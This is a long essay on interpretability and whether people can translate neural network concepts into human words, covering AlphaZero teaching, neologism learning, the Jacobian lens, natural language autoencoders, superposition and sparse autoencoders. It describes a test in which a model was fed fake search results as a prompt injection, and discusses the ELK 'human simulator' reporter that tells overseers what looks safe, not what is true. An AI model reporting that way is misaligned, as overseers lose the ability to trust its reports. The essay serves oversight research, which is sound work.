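In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that AlphaGo may have recognized a pattern on the board that people had never thought of. They say nobody yet understands the general idea behind the move.

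Chess has gone better. Researchers had already found patterns inside chess programs that correspond to human notions such as king safety. Lisa Schut and colleagues, whose study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, looked instead for concepts that human players lacked. They searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and then tried to teach what they found to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. Hewitt and colleagues report that the teaching worked, and conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable. (Been Kim is an author of both papers, so this isn't an outsider's assessment.)

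AlphaZero has no community of speakers, but the grandmasters had other advantages that Kuhn lacked. Researchers can set up any position and record the program's move as often as they like, which no historian can do with Aristotle. The player and the program also share a board, a set of rules and a definition of winning. A student who thinks she has grasped a concept can check whether it leads her to the program's move in a new position.

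This supports a much narrower claim than "anyone can become bilingual". Schut and colleagues chose the pupils because they were among the strongest players alive. Hewitt and colleagues explain this choice with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn, with help, things just beyond what they can do alone. Schut and colleagues also looked for concepts that were both new and teachable, so their success doesn't show what fraction of AlphaZero's concepts a person could learn.

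Models of proteins and weather are harder to learn from than chess models. A protein model takes in strings of letters that stand for amino acids, and nobody has practised reading these strings for a lifetime, as grandmasters have practised chess. Researchers can compare the model's internal patterns with catalogues of known protein parts and name the patterns that match well. A pattern that matches nothing in the catalogues could be a discovery or noise. To find out, someone would have to work out what the pattern predicts about a protein and test it in a laboratory, which takes far longer than trying a chess move.

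### Concepts that only one side has

Hewitt and colleagues picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, with some concepts shared and others belonging only to people or only to machines. They expect even the shared concepts to differ on close inspection, so that a model's notion of whether a text is positive, or whether a piece of code is good, isn't quite a person's. They assume this without trying to prove it. The network dimension for "animal" that also covered wire mesh is a measured example of such a difference.

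They propose coining new words, as people do for each other whenever a useful idea takes too long to describe. A good new word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and "thing" conveys almost nothing. Explanations of neural networks can fail in the same two ways. A complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to use, and a list of its test scores leaves out how the network got them.

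A new word can also keep researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would add a small M, for "machine", to "sentiment", as a reminder that the concept is the machine's and overlaps with ours in ways nobody has yet worked out. Such a mark could also have helped Kuhn's bilingual historian, who has to keep track of which theory's vocabulary is in use.

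One objection is that the gap will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people still can't understand adversarial examples, and that machines which outperform people will widen the gap because they will do things we don't yet know how to do. But superior performance alone is weak evidence of a wider gap. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at multiplication using arithmetic that children learn, and a model could likewise surpass people by applying familiar concepts faster and more consistently. The chess study is better evidence because it found unfamiliar concepts as well as superior play.

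Another objection is that English can already describe anything, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, so their title sounds stronger than their argument. They object that long descriptions are clumsy. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They don't discuss another problem, which is that a long description of a machine's concept, like the list of Copernicus's six planets, may fit every case people have looked at without telling them how to apply the concept to new ones.

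### Adding a word to a language model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put the proposal into practice in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which the rest of the network takes as input. The researchers added an invented word to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and initially gave it the embedding of an existing word unrelated to the intended meaning. They added "Give me a ___ answer" to each of 700 questions, with the invented word in the gap, and paired the questions with answers that had some property, such as being flattering. They then trained only the new word's embedding, until the model reliably gave answers with that property when prompted with the word.

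They then asked Gemma what the word meant. The training had included no definition, but Gemma often gave a sensible one. It described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers call this *self-verbalization*. To test a description, they put it in place of the invented word and measured whether it changed Gemma's answers in the same way, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*. For longer descriptions, they gave Gemma a twelve-item questionnaire, and a stronger model condensed Gemma's answers into one instruction.

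The table shows how far each version moved Gemma's behaviour on 100 new questions from its ordinary behaviour (0 percent) towards that of the training examples (100 percent).

| Property of the answers | Invented word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
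| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions nearly always had some effect, and on average they reproduced most of the invented word's effect. But a description can pass this test without having the right meaning. The one for wrong answers scored 127 percent, yet it is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, leave sentences incomplete and make spelling mistakes. Someone who read it would conclude that the invented word meant "answer uselessly", when the training examples showed incorrect answers. Following the instruction does make the answers wrong, but many other instructions would do the same.

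All seven properties are also human concepts that the researchers taught to a model, whereas eliciting what a model knows requires people to learn concepts from the model. In a further experiment that comes closer to this, the researchers trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. This property has no ordinary name, and nobody could recognize it just by reading. With the new word, 67 percent of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28 percent when its instructions contained five examples instead. People and models can therefore share a word for something people can't recognize unaided, as long as people can measure it.

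### An old word with a new meaning

In Hewitt and colleagues' work on neologisms, Gemma learned an invented word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for synonyms, its list included "lack". Asking an unmodified Gemma to "give me a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that means "brief" to these models but not to people.

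"Only" may be too strong. The label depends on the researchers' sense of how people would interpret the word, and a person who received this strange request might also guess that something should be left out. Some of the other synonyms look more like leftovers from the invented words' starting point than discoveries about flattery or error. The invented words for flattery and for wrong answers both started with the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the flattery word were "unmatched", "unrivaled", "uncommon" and "unique", and its synonyms for the wrong-answer word were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". But in plug-in evaluation, which uses the ordinary English word in an unchanged model, "unrivaled" still moved the answers a quarter of the way towards flattery. So models do respond to some familiar words in ways we wouldn't expect from their dictionary definitions.

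The danger is a word that people rely on, such as "safe", whose meaning in the model matches ours in every ordinary case but differs elsewhere. Such a mismatch could well be worse than a missing concept. If the SmartVault's predictor had nothing corresponding to "diamond", a reporter trained to answer questions about the diamond would do badly even on easy scenes, and the engineers would notice the problem. But if the reporter uses "the diamond is safe" for every situation in which the video would satisfy the owner, it is the human simulator again. Its fault can now be described as giving "safe" the wrong meaning, an error that easy scenes never expose.

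Kuhn first read Aristotle's "motion" in its modern sense, and noticed the mistake because some of Aristotle's sentences came out absurd. The change in "planet" was easier to detect, because anyone could ask an astronomer whether the word included the sun. People can question a chatbot the same way, and far more persistently. They can ask whether a diamond is "safe", then whether the stone in the case is the same stone the owner put there, and treat any disagreement between the answers as a warning. This helps only if "stone" and "same" haven't changed meaning along with "safe", which they may have if the chatbot's words depend on each other the way "force" and "mass" do.

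Kuhn's success depended on most of the other words already matching, and language models come closer to meeting this condition than any other kind of network. They are therefore the best candidates for bilingual conversation. But the same overlap makes a word with a shifted meaning hard to spot, because a listener who understands nearly every word has little reason to ask about the one that differs.

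### What a language model is ready to say

A language model's internal activity might contain concepts that the model never expresses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed a way to look for concepts that a model is ready to express, working mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model processes text in a series of stages, or *layers*. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for every word or piece of a word in the text, and the list at the last layer determines what the model writes next. The researchers changed the numbers at an earlier layer very slightly and calculated how the numbers at the last layer changed in response, both at that point in the text and at every later point. They averaged these effects over a thousand varied texts:

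J = average of (change in final h ÷ change in earlier h)

J is a table of numbers, with one such table for each layer. Mathematicians call a table of this sort a Jacobian, so the method is the *Jacobian lens*. To read the activity h at some layer, researchers multiply it by J and then by W, the table with which the model itself turns its final activity into a score for every word:

scores = W × J × h

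(This description omits a rescaling step.) The highest-scoring words are those that this activity tends, across many contexts, to make the model say sooner or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to mention spiders from whatever a spider leads to in one particular sentence.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The lens shows "spider" at the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activity that corresponds to "spider" with the part that corresponds to "ant", the answer changed to 6. The same procedure gave the expected new answer for 70 percent of 50 such questions. So the word the lens showed named something the model was using.

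The lens can also reveal what a model leaves out of its reply. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing program returned invented search results which alleged that Anthropic had deployed unsafe models. The reply ignored the results without explanation. At a point inside the fake results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". ("Prompt injection" is the trick of hiding instructions or lies in material that a model will read.)

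These sayable concepts make up a small part of the model's activity. At any point in the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's words are active, and together they never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in that activity. The researchers also recorded the activity that a topic produces when a user asks about it, and the part that the lens's words could express held only 6 to 7 percent of the variation.

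The model's answers depended almost entirely on that small, expressible part. When asked to think of an item in a category and name it, the model often named a different item if the researchers swapped that part. The replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when the researchers swapped the much larger remainder.

### What lies outside

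Much of the rest seems to be routine processing, such as handling grammar and tracking position in a line. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares it to the brain's control of posture and breathing. Gurnee and colleagues tested the comparison with a passage in Spanish. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activity that the lens can read, the model said that the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the activity that produced the Spanish sentences didn't depend on the word "Spanish".

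Another experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. While the model did this, no numbers appeared on the lens, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared on the lens and the model answered "46". The same replacement then changed its answer to "65".

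We therefore can't conclude that 90 percent of the activity is impossible to put into words. The lens picked up the character count during a task where the model was asked for it, but not during one where it wasn't. Similarly, a fluent speaker puts an adjective in the right place without thinking "adjective", but can usually name the word class when asked.

But the researchers picked cases for which English already has a name: a language, a tense, a number of characters. The lens can only produce words from the model's vocabulary, so it could hardly have found anything else. Some of its lists made no sense to Gurnee and colleagues, who don't know whether the cause was noise, concepts without a one-word name, or their own failure to recognize something. The lens produced nothing readable from roughly the first third of the model's layers. It also shows only a list, so "spider", "legs" and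 "eight" could appear together without any indication of how they are related. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses part of this problem by scoring whole phrases against the activity, so that "prompt injection" need not appear as two separate words. This doesn't help with concepts that nobody has named.

### Training a model to describe activity in sentences

Another approach is to train a model to write the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using two copies of the model under study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, takes a list of numbers that the model computed at one point in a text and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only those paragraphs and is trained to reproduce the numbers. The researchers rewarded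 the verbalizer whenever the reconstructor came close.

This reward doesn't require the paragraphs to make sense. The researchers first trained both copies on another model's ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each point. The pair recovered 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the numbers after that stage, and 60 to 80 percent after full training.

The two copies might have invented a private code in which English words meant something else. To check, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse each time, so most of the information didn't depend on the exact words or their order. These tests only partly protect against shifted meanings, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model under study. If that model treated "safe" as "looks safe", it might treat the French word the same way,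 and the translated description would still work.

Descriptions of this kind have already been useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before anything in the message gave a reason for it. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired an English translation of a question with an answer in the original language, and they then found such examples, which people could check without relying on the descriptions.

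The descriptions also get details wrong. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, which didn't fall with training, and they advise readers to trust the general themes more than the specifics. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that recovering the numbers shows that a description picks out the right activity, even if it describes that activity wrongly.

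Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether these descriptions contain anything that the model wouldn't report if asked. They used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and three kinds of text: blog posts by people in three age groups, prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by writers with nine first languages. They asked Qwen for the author's age group, the period or the writer's first language, using 32 wordings of the question. They gave it either the text or only descriptions of its own activity at four to eight random points in the text. With almost every wording, it did better from the descriptions.

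This is good evidence that a model's activity can contain information missing from its answers, and that a trained describer can express it in plain English. Part of the gain may come from the describer's extra training, which Qwen didn't have. Everything tested was also within human vocabulary, because the researchers chose an age, a date and a language in advance so that they could mark the answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen just from reading the text.

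Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training can make the descriptions less useful. Descriptions of historical period, and of the method behind a mathematical answer, improved at first and then got worse, even as the reconstructor recovered the numbers more accurately. This is probably because the reward favours whatever helps the reconstructor, and repeating the original text would help it a great deal without telling a reader anything new.

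This also explains how a few paragraphs can recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation when the Jacobian lens's words cover less than 10 percent. The reconstructor is a copy of the same model, so from a description of a comic rhyme about a rabbit it can produce most of the activity such a rhyme would cause. That includes the grammatical housekeeping, which the description doesn't have to mention. Recovery kept improving with training, though more and more slowly, so some of the remaining 20 to 40 percent reflects how long the researchers trained. The shortfall therefore doesn't measure how much can't be put into words.

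### What a new word cannot repair

None of these methods has found a concept that people could not describe, and none was well suited to finding one. The pessimist's lesson doesn't require such a concept, only that people and models sort the same things into kinds that lead to conflicting expectations.

Coining words meets this condition in some cases but not in others. Suppose OpenAI's sentiment unit counted sarcastic praise as positive. A sarcastic review could then be positive in the machine's sense and negative in ours, which looks like the overlap that Kuhn ruled out. But we would use the machine's sense to predict what the model does next, and ours to predict whether the customer comes back. Both words can stay in use because they serve different purposes.

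A model's concepts compete with a person's when both are used to predict the same thing. A weather model might sort storms by a pattern that cuts across meteorologists' warm and cold fronts. Forecasters could name the pattern and learn to recognize it by studying thousands of maps, much as grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. They would then have two ways to classify the same storm, which would sometimes lead to different rain forecasts. If the new classification kept giving the right forecast, they would have to stop predicting with the old one, as astronomers did with Ptolemy's "planet". They could still say which storms their predecessors would have called warm fronts and report where it rained yesterday.

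## How many concepts a model has and how they are stored

Each scientific revolution that Kuhn studied changed a small group of terms that people learn together, such as "force", "mass" and "weight", and left thousands of other words alone, so a historian who got stuck knew roughly where to look. A network's concepts might also differ from ours in only a small group. Forecasters could cope with one new way to classify storms, for example, much as astronomers coped with a new meaning for "planet". But a network's concepts might instead differ slightly everywhere, in more places than anybody could list.

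To tell these cases apart, we need a way to compare and count the concepts in two systems. Long before chatbots existed, philosophers were arguing about whether comparing them is possible.

### Comparing patterns across networks

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), the philosopher Paul Churchland used neural networks to explain what it is to hold a theory. A layer of three units turns every input into three numbers, which we can treat as a point in three-dimensional space. Training moves the points so that inputs that need the same response land close together. Churchland called the typical point in such a cluster a *prototype*, and proposed that people understand a thing when it activates one of their prototypes. On this view, a theory is a way of dividing up the space. A scientific revolution changes the division or applies an old prototype to new things, as when physicists began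 to treat light as a kind of wave. Robert McCauley points out in *Brainwork*, his review of the book, that many of Churchland's accounts, including those of theory and conceptual change, rest on the single idea of a prototype.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that nobody could compare two such spaces. If a concept is a position in a space, two people share it only if their spaces have the same dimensions. But two networks can have different numbers of units, and no unit in one has an obvious partner in the other. To pair them up, we would already have to know which units mean the same thing, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor and Lepore also argued that if a concept's meaning is its position relative to every other concept, then what someone means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb". Kuhn thought that meanings depend on each other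 within small groups, but according to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland's view extends this dependence to a person's whole vocabulary, which would make communication and scientific progress impossible.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that meanings depend on their relations to one another, but argued that we can compare those relations without matching units. Two maps of a country may have different scales and put north in different places, but their tables of distances between cities will still agree. Laakso and Cottrell likewise gave two networks the same *m* inputs, calculated the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances between pairs of points in each network, and then calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of units, because a distance is a single number however many units a network has.

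They tested this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample consisted of light readings at 12 wavelengths. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the readings in several ways, such as decimals or strings of binary digits, and trained five networks on each version. The correlations between networks with the same encoding were all above 0.87. Networks trained on three different encodings of the light readings still had correlations above 0.8, although the binary inputs had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the other two encodings. A fourth encoding just numbered the samples in order, and networks trained on it matched the rest less well.

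The experiment refutes the claim that comparison is impossible. It is weaker evidence that networks develop similar representations without shared training, because all of these networks learned the same five labels for the same samples. A layer of three units also has few ways to arrange five colours so that they stay separate.

Laakso and Cottrell published a longer version in 2000. Churchland had already declared the challenge answered in a 1998 article, and Fodor and Lepore replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that similarity is no substitute for sameness. A man who is comatose on his deathbed is in a state quite similar to being dead, but he is not dead. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as similar to diamonds as they can, but people who want diamonds still don't want the imitations. Two similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect it is can matter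 a great deal.

I think this objection is stronger against similarity scores as a test of translation than against Churchland's theory of mind. The owner of the SmartVault needs a reporter that outputs "no" when a thief leaves a good imitation on the pedestal. A concept very similar to our concept of a diamond might cover both the real diamond and the imitation.

Neuroscientists faced the same matching problem when they compared brain recordings with computer models, and Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, turned the comparison of distances into a general method. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues later argued that this method can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how a system works, which could explain why comparisons between primate vision and neural networks have produced contradictory results. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of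 representational geometry*, argue that comparing distances pair by pair misses the overall shape of the space. The method also doesn't show how many concepts differ. A correlation of 0.8 might mean that two networks disagree greatly about a few concepts, as Ptolemy and Copernicus did, or slightly about all of them.

### Storing more features than there are units

To count differences, researchers have to split a network's activity into separate concepts. They can't just count units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as the cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies that Freiesleben discusses. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activity and letting the directions overlap slightly.

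Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). One of their networks had to compress five numbers into two units and then reconstruct them. If all five numbers were usually nonzero at once, it kept two and ignored the others. If each was only occasionally nonzero, it stored all five, each as a direction pointing to a different corner of a pentagon.

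A space with *d* dimensions has room for exactly *d* directions at right angles to one another. It has room for many more if we accept directions that are nearly at right angles. We can measure the overlap between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. If no two directions may overlap by more than ε, the number that fit is at least

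N = e^(dε²/4)

The proof uses randomly chosen directions. The chance that any given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). For the value of N above, this is less than one, so at least one choice of directions must have no such pairs.

The table gives this guaranteed number for 768 dimensions, the size of a layer's activity in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019), and for 4,096, a common size in later models.

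| Largest overlap | Smallest angle | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 7 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 2,200 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.3 | 73° | 32 million | 10⁴⁰ |

The exponential growth depends heavily on ε, which people often don't mention when they quote it. With 768 dimensions and an overlap of 0.1, the formula guarantees only seven directions, even though 768 fit at right angles. The formula gives a minimum, so more may fit. It also doesn't show how many of the available directions a network uses, so we can't work out how many concepts a model has from the size of its layers.

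Overlap causes errors because a network reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. Five others, each at full strength and each overlapping by 0.2, could together look the same as the feature being read. If the overlaps are random, they partly cancel, and the typical error is about √(k/d), where k is the number of other active features and d is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, that is 0.23 for 40 active features and 0.72 for 400. A network can therefore store a huge number of features only if it uses few of them at a time.

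Some concepts may need more than one direction to represent them. Researchers have found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Each day's position on the circle matters as much as the plane the circle lies in.

### Building a dictionary

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It expresses the activity of the network under study as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small using a typical procedure.

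1. They ran GPT-2 on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded its activity at one layer. Each recording, x, is a list of 768 numbers.
2. The SAE gives every entry in the dictionary a score: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). W_enc and b_enc are adjustable numbers, and σ turns negative scores into zero. An entry is active if its score is above zero.
3. The SAE rebuilds the activity from the scores: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one entry's direction, so x̂ adds up the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant.
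4. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f) as small as possible. The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. S(f) is larger when more entries are active or their scores are higher, and λ sets how much this counts.
5. People or language models read the passages in which an entry is most active, and give it a label.

The penalty in the fourth step makes the SAE use few entries at a time, because a network in superposition probably does so. Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary before they start. Leask and colleagues tried sizes from 768 to 98,304.

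| Dictionary size | Entries active at once | Rebuilding error | Predictive ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column shows how well GPT-2 predicts text when the rebuilt activity replaces the real activity, on a scale where removing the activity scores 0 percent. Each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by less than the one before, and the results don't suggest a size at which the dictionary would be complete.

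Dictionaries for larger models are much bigger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with about 34 million entries on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company has since replaced. At a minute per entry, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to read it. About two thirds of the entries never became active on the researchers' test sample, but reading the rest would still take about a century. Even the largest GPT-2 dictionary, which covers one layer of a model outdated since 2020, would take most of a working year.

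These sums are easy to misuse, because language models can do the reading, although someone has to check their labels. A reader who only wants to estimate what share of a dictionary is unfamiliar could read a thousand random entries in 17 hours. It is harder to interpret an entry that seems to respond to nothing in particular, which could be a concept that people lack or a flaw in the SAE.

### Whether the entries are the right ones to count

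Different methods can produce different inventories of concepts, which makes an inventory less useful. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, an entry may split into several narrower ones, which they call *feature splitting*. In one early example, an entry for base64, a code that writes computer data as ordinary characters, became three entries in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

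Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain things that smaller ones miss. This is a more serious problem than splitting, which is like a biologist's choice between counting species and counting subspecies. They added entries one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768. An entry that reduced the rebuilding error supplied something new, while one that increased it duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. As a rule of thumb, they treated an entry as new if its overlap with every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and 657 entries met this test. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary overlapped with it by only about 0.3.

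Researchers could add new entries to the smaller dictionary one at a time. Before adding an entry that overlapped with existing ones, they had to remove those, sometimes swapping a whole group at once. This is rather like being unable to add "heliocentric planet" to Ptolemy's vocabulary while his own "planet" is still in use. The comparison is limited, because the SAE's problem is double counting, while Kuhn's was conflicting expectations. Still, the result is some evidence that a network's activity can be divided into parts that researchers can handle separately or in small groups.

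The concepts that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds may not be basic ones. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and two would be active for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine entries, one for each combination, and only one would be active. Training penalises having many entries active at once, so it favours the larger SAE, although "blue square" contains nothing beyond "blue" and "square".

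To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions in their 49,152-entry dictionary. This *meta-SAE* had to rebuild each direction from a new set of 2,304 directions, using about four on average. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as "science and scientists", "famous people", "German", "space and astronomy" and "words starting with a capital E". The parts of an entry for rugby included "words starting with R" and "references to Ireland". They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the labels of an entry's parts and asked it to pick that entry from five. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

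The 2,304 directions accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the larger dictionary, so much of it was not a combination of these parts. The parts also don't define an entry the way "unmarried" and "man" define "bachelor". Someone who knew only that an entry involved a famous German scientist whose name starts with E could not infer relativity. The experiment does show that the number of entries in a dictionary isn't the number of basic concepts, because a shorter list can express much of a longer one.

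Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find *canonical units*, a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They studied only two fairly small language models and no dictionary as large as Anthropic's, and they accept that another method might find canonical units. They advise researchers to choose whatever dictionary size suits the task. That is sensible advice for changing a model's behaviour, but it leaves no definite answer to how many of the model's concepts differ from ours.

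Later work has not restored confidence in the inventory. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs can learn substantially different dictionaries when only their random starting numbers differ. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden redundancy, as well as entries that respond to several unrelated things, which SAEs were supposed to eliminate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) returns to a more basic check, comparing SAEs with random baselines. Some evidence is more favorable to translation. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that networks agree more than they seem to, as we would expect if they stored the same features but distributed them differently across their units.

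Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, since researchers can't see them and have to posit them to explain what a network does. Physicists came to accept atoms partly because Jean Perrin, in the early twentieth century, gathered estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance from about a dozen different phenomena, and they nearly agreed. But nobody has counted the features of a language model in several independent ways and got the same number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field depends on a conjecture, which they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it does well on new cases.

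### Finding anything in anything

An SAE may fail to find concepts that a network has. A more flexible method can also find concepts that the network doesn't have.

Researchers often test a proposed explanation by intervening in the network. For example, if a text introduces Juana and then Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave something to", a language model should continue with "Juana". It might check whether the giver was introduced first or second, then name the other person. To test this, researchers also run the model on a text in which the first person is the giver. They copy the activity thought to hold the result of this check from that run into the run about Juana and Kristi. If the explanation is right, the model's answer should change to "Kristi". The explanation's score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

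The researchers first have to find the part of the activity that holds the result. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to look for it. The simplest used the network's own units. The standard method rotated the activity into new coordinates, so the result could lie along any set of directions. The most flexible used another neural network to rewrite the activity in almost any way, provided the rewriting was reversible. Gradient descent adjusted both the rotation and the rewriting network to make the swaps succeed.

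They proved that, with no limit on this flexibility, the search can match any network to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as with all possible texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activity, at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
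- The network gives the right answers.

If different inputs always produce different activity, the activity identifies the input. A flexible enough rewriting can therefore recover the input, run the proposed algorithm on it, and produce new activity that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The swap then succeeds because of the computation in the rewriting.

Their experiments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. They used the Juana-and-Kristi task with language models from the Pythia family, which ranged from 31 million to 410 million adjustable numbers. Only the two largest had learned the task. With the flexible method, the proposed algorithm scored 100 percent even in untrained models of every size, whose numbers were still random. A model with random numbers isn't carrying out this algorithm or any other useful one. In a different task, which asks whether two pairs of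 items are both equal or both unequal, the flexible method scored over 80 percent on an untrained network.

Rotation gave more believable results. As the largest Pythia model trained, the score with rotation roughly followed the model's own improvement at the task, while the flexible method scored near 100 percent almost throughout. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for the idea that networks store concepts as directions, but they admitted that they couldn't justify the inference formally. A method limited to rotation may miss a concept that isn't stored as a direction. A more flexible method could find it, but could also detect a concept the model doesn't have, and they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

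One of their tests partly addresses this problem. The flexible method's score dropped sharply when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the sentences used to fit it, probably because the rewriting had learned what to do with particular names. The method did cope with new sentences that used familiar names, but a translation that works for new names, sentences and scenes is harder to fake. The test is less useful for ELK, because nobody can check the answer in the scenes where the owner most needs the translation.

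A reporter also maps a network's activity to human terms, so it can fail in the same way. If it is powerful enough, it may become the human simulator by recovering the video from the predictor's state and computing what a person would conclude from it.

### What a penalty on complexity selects

Keeping the reporter simple may not be a sufficient precaution. Christiano and colleagues point out that if two reporters fit the training answers equally well, a penalty on complexity selects the one with the shorter description. The human simulator's length, H, is fixed, while the direct translator's length, T, can grow with the predictor, so the penalty selects the human simulator whenever T is greater than H.

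Christiano and colleagues considered training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. T then covers only a few concepts, while H stays nearly as long as before, because a person's beliefs about the diamond depend on much else that they know. A large enough predictor could still make T longer than H.

The size of T depends on how the network stores the concept, and the experiments on superposition allow a rough estimate. If "the diamond is on the pedestal" is one direction in a layer of 4,096 units, the translator needs about 4,096 numbers, which is surely far fewer than a model of human reasoning needs. If the concept is instead spread over 1,000 directions, each standing for the diamond in different circumstances, the translator needs about 4 million numbers, and the two are much closer in size. If researchers already had a dictionary of 34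 million entries and didn't count its length, the translator could identify each entry with about 25 bits, and 1,000 entries would take up about as much space as a page or two of text.

The number of concepts in a model matters less than the number of separate rules needed to express a human concept in the model's terms. A translation can be short even when it involves many variables, as with the rule that a diamond is wherever carbon atoms form a certain lattice. It becomes long when the human concept has many unrelated special cases, and nobody has measured how common that is in large models.

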